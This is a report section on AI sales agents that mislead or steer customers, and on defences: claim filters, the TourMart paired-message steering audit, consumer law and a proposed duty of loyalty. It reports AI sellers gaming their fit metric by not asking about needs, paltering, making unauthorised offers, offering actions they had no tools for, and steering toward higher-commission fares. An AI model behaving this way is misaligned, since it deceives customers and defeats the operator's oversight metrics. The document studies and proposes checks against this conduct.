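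An AI seller could learn to influence how its fit is measured. For example, if it never asks the Lisbon traveller about the arrival time, Fare A doesn't conflict with any need the traveller has stated. A minimum average fit of 90% would also allow an AI seller to missell to one customer in ten, and those customers might all be inexperienced. The operator could reduce both problems by listing questions the AI seller has to ask and applying the minimum separately to first-time customers.

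Rewarding an agent for sales that last requires waiting long enough to see which ones are refunded or cancelled. Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent Javo measured revenue after subtracting refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended. This left almost six months for a booking from early May to be refunded or cancelled, but only about a month for one from late September. A Christmas holiday booked in September and cancelled in November would still have counted as a success.

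Companies have already trained sales agents with more than one goal. At Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business, Zeng, Chen and colleagues used three kinds of reward to train an agent to negotiate prices (*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, 2025). The rewards came from a model trained on preferences, an AI judge, and fixed rules that checked things like numbers and formatting. The agent was not allowed to overpromise or make up facts.

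One dialogue system limits what its agent can promise. Human experts tested it on 45 cases chosen because earlier conversations had gone badly. It fixed 42 of them, though only 34 of the fixes were clean. In a trial covering 9,653 real conversations, it completed its task more often than an existing dialogue system, by about 6 percentage points. This suggests that a company can limit what an agent promises and still have it persuade people. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

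### Checking claims before customers see them

A false claim can't win a sale if the customer never reads it. Checking claims before customers see them therefore reduces d, the added chance of making a sale by misleading someone, whereas the effect of a later fine depends on p and F.

In Tannenbaum's trial, a filter checked both AI agents' prices, discounts and policy statements against shop data that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Sensitive products had stricter limits. On beauty and food sites, the agents could make a health claim only if it appeared in the shop's own product text. On financial advice sites, they could explain the service and book consultations but not recommend investments.

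These checks missed some unauthorised offers. Auditors found three in 2,000 conversations with the GPT-5.2 agent and none in 2,000 with Javo. Unauthorised discounts also led to pauses on two sites, totalling five days. Every agent in the trial had the filter, so the trial can't show how many false claims the filter prevented.

The filter should cover what the agent offers to do as well as what it says about the product. In Tannenbaum's test of sales instructions, the model offered to do something it had no tools for in four of five cases as a sales representative and in two of five as a general assistant. For example, it offered to ship a cable and to hold a venue. A program could compare each offer with the list of actions the agent can perform.

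Paltering is harder to block. "The airline takes suitcases up to 23 kilos" matches the airline's policy, so the filter would let it through. The operator could require any reply recommending Fare A to mention the $75 charge if the traveller has mentioned a suitcase. Such rules work for known charges and conditions, but nobody can list every fact that might matter to a customer. The shop's data can also be wrong, or out of date if it checks prices only once a day.

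### Auditing the same offer with two messages

Even an honest operator may not know whether its AI seller steers people, because sales figures don't show whether a booking came from good advice or from pressure. *TourMart* presents an audit that tries to separate the two by changing only the message.

The audit begins with an invented travel market of a few hotels, airlines and travellers. A small Qwen model, told to maximise commission, acts as the travel site. It recommends a package to each traveller and writes a message about it.

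Another model, the reader, receives the traveller's profile, the package and the message. It scores how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy the message is, how risky the package seems and how urgent the decision feels. A formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

value − price + effect of message ≥ required gain

where

effect of message = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

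The effect can't exceed 5% of the traveller's budget in either direction.

The audit then repeats the decision with the same traveller and package but a plain message that gives only the package, price, commission rate and extras. It measures steering as the difference in acceptance between the two messages.

Suppose a traveller has a budget of $2,000 and requires a gain of at least $50. The package is worth $30 more to them than it costs. If all four scores are zero with the plain message, the traveller refuses. If the sales message raises only the fit score, to 0.5, it adds $30, for a total of $60, so the traveller accepts.

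| Reader model | Pairs tested | Accepted only with the sales message | Accepted only with the plain message | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 143 | 12 | 1 | 7.69 points |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 143 | 5 | 0 | 3.50 points |

The result for Qwen is statistically significant, while the result for Llama could be due to chance. In a later test with 270 pairs and the Llama reader, the difference was 2.96 points, which is statistically significant.

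These figures don't show how much a real travel site steers people, because the travellers are simulated and the acceptance formula is an assumption that nobody has checked against real bookings. *TourMart* also uses only cases close to the point where a message could change the decision, which makes steering look more common than it would be among all travellers. The seller was also poor. An automatic check classified 55.9% of its messages as refusals or hedging, and the audit's limit was 20%.

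The plain message is also an imperfect comparison because it discloses the commission rate, so the audit can't separate the effect of removing sales language from the effect of disclosure. The Llama reader rated the packages as a much better fit for the travellers than the Qwen reader did, even when both saw the plain message. A regulator could therefore get a different answer by changing the reader.

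The audit's most important gap for the Lisbon traveller is that both messages recommend the same package. If a site always offered Fare A instead of Fare B but described it neutrally, an auditor might find no steering. The auditor could test for this by swapping the two commissions while keeping the fares and the traveller the same. If the recommendation changed, and the auditor had repeated the test often enough to rule out chance, the commission must have influenced it.

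Audits of this kind raise p, the chance of being caught, but only if someone acts on the results. The auditor also needs the exact program behind a reported figure, because a written description of the test is not always enough to reproduce it accurately. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, they found three hidden faults in their own setup, each of which shifted a result by tens of percentage points.

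### Laws and company rules

Consumer law already applies to AI sellers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Several proposals would add to it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would mean for an AI seller |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | No unfair or deceptive practices |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | In force | No misleading statements or omissions |
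| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | No misleading statements or omissions |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force for online platforms | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | A ban on deceptive interfaces for every trader |
| Duty of loyalty for AI agents | Proposed by scholars and campaigners | Putting the user's interests first |

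Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. That could include paltering about the suitcase charge, even if every statement is true. The agency's endorsement guides call for disclosure of commercial ties that may affect how people interpret a recommendation. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that these disclosures depend on people being able to see where the advertisement is. When commission shapes an assistant's whole answer, there may be no separate advertisement to label.

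The FTC proposed a policy on AI in July 2026, but it mainly concerns politics. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the policy would treat chatbot answers that reflect "ideological objectives" as a possible violation of Section 5. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the policy to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

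*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, holds a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

The CMA tells businesses not to mislead customers through what their agents say or leave out. In one of its examples, an AI agent finds the cheapest deals, and the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. It should also have someone with suitable experience review the conversations regularly. A travel site that left cheaper fares off the list without saying so would probably break these rules, even if everything its AI seller wrote was true.

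The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the existing directive on unfair practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would let the Commission investigate some widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The ban on deceptive interfaces would cover every online trader, including those that aren't platforms. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the act would not apply until 12 months after it comes into force.

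*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. *TourMart* notes that existing laws prohibit manipulation and deception without specifying how a company should measure either in an AI seller's writing.

AI companies' own rules can be more detailed. OpenAI, for example, bans pressure tactics by merchants' Business Agents. Advertising placed inside an answer, as in *AdSteer*, would conflict with OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. Such rules are useful because a company can remove an agent that breaks them from its service without going to court, but it can also rewrite them whenever it likes. Publishing a rule creates some legal risk for the company, since breaking a public promise to consumers can itself be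 deceptive.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and some financial advisers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Clients rely on these advisers because they lack the knowledge to check the advice, which makes them easy to exploit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for designing conversational agents to meet a similar standard. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty to the developers of AI assistants, who should not make design choices that put profit ahead of users' welfare.

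According to Owens and Law (2026) in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an AI agent with a duty of loyalty that was booking someone's holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's needs, even if another flight earned its developer a larger payment. Secret instructions from the operator could also breach the duty when they conflict with what the user wants, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025).

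A duty of loyalty would change what a regulator has to prove, as well as the penalty, F. Under ordinary consumer law, a regulator usually has to show that an AI seller was likely to mislead people. Under a duty of loyalty, it might be enough to show that the commission influenced the recommendation, which the test with swapped commissions could detect. Hiding the commission from the model would then be a practical way for an operator to comply.

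It is hard to decide which AI agents should owe a duty of loyalty. Buyers don't expect a car dealer to recommend a rival's car, and the agent on a merchant's own website is in much the same position. Owens and Law note that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. The duty therefore suits a general assistant or a "trip assistant" that presents itself as working for the traveller. A merchant's agent could act as a dealer, without that duty, if it made its role clear and obeyed the ordinary rules against deception.

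### The operators' case against strict limits

Operators worry that strict limits would lose them honest sales. A legitimate seller can persuade someone by answering their doubts. If the Lisbon traveller hesitates over the price of Fare B, the AI seller should be free to argue that a nonstop flight is worth $40 more to someone who can't miss a wedding. A filter that allowed only comparisons it could prove would block this argument. The agent could then end up like the one in *TourMart*, which hedged or refused more than half the time.

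Tannenbaum's trial gives this argument some support. Javo resolved a customer's objection in 60% of conversations, compared with 39% for the GPT-5.2 agent, and it more often tied its recommendations to a need the customer had stated (78% compared with 58%). On the sites with staffed chat, it converted about as many customers as human sales associates did and cost $0.06 per conversation, compared with $3.40 for the associates. Rules that made such agents impractical could leave many customers of small shops with no one to ask.

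But the same research gives little reason to think that limits on false claims reduce sales much. Leaving the examples of limits out of Javo's training barely changed how well it sold to simulated customers.

Walmart has reported that shoppers who used its agent, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't, which Owens and Law cite as a warning. This doesn't show how persuasive Sparky is, because people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help. It also doesn't show whether the extra purchases were good ones. If limits on an agent reduce sales because customers now understand what they are buying, the operator loses only the sales that the limits should prevent.

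Another argument is that commission pays for services people can use for free. Many travellers would rather use a free site than pay for advice, so this is a good reason not to ban all commission, but it is a weaker reason to allow steering. If 3% of conversations end in a booking and every booking pays $30, the site earns an average of 90 cents per conversation. That is 15 times what Javo's conversations cost to run, though a travel site has many other expenses. A site could therefore cover the cost of its AI seller even if every fare paid the same commission.

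Industry groups also object to vague rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, told the European Commission that existing law already covers manipulative design, false urgency and misleading advertising, and that a general duty of "fairness by design" would create unclear standards. A rule that requires the baggage charge to appear beside the fare is easier to follow than one that requires an AI seller to be fair. But an AI seller trained to maximise sales may find ways to mislead customers that precise rules don't cover.
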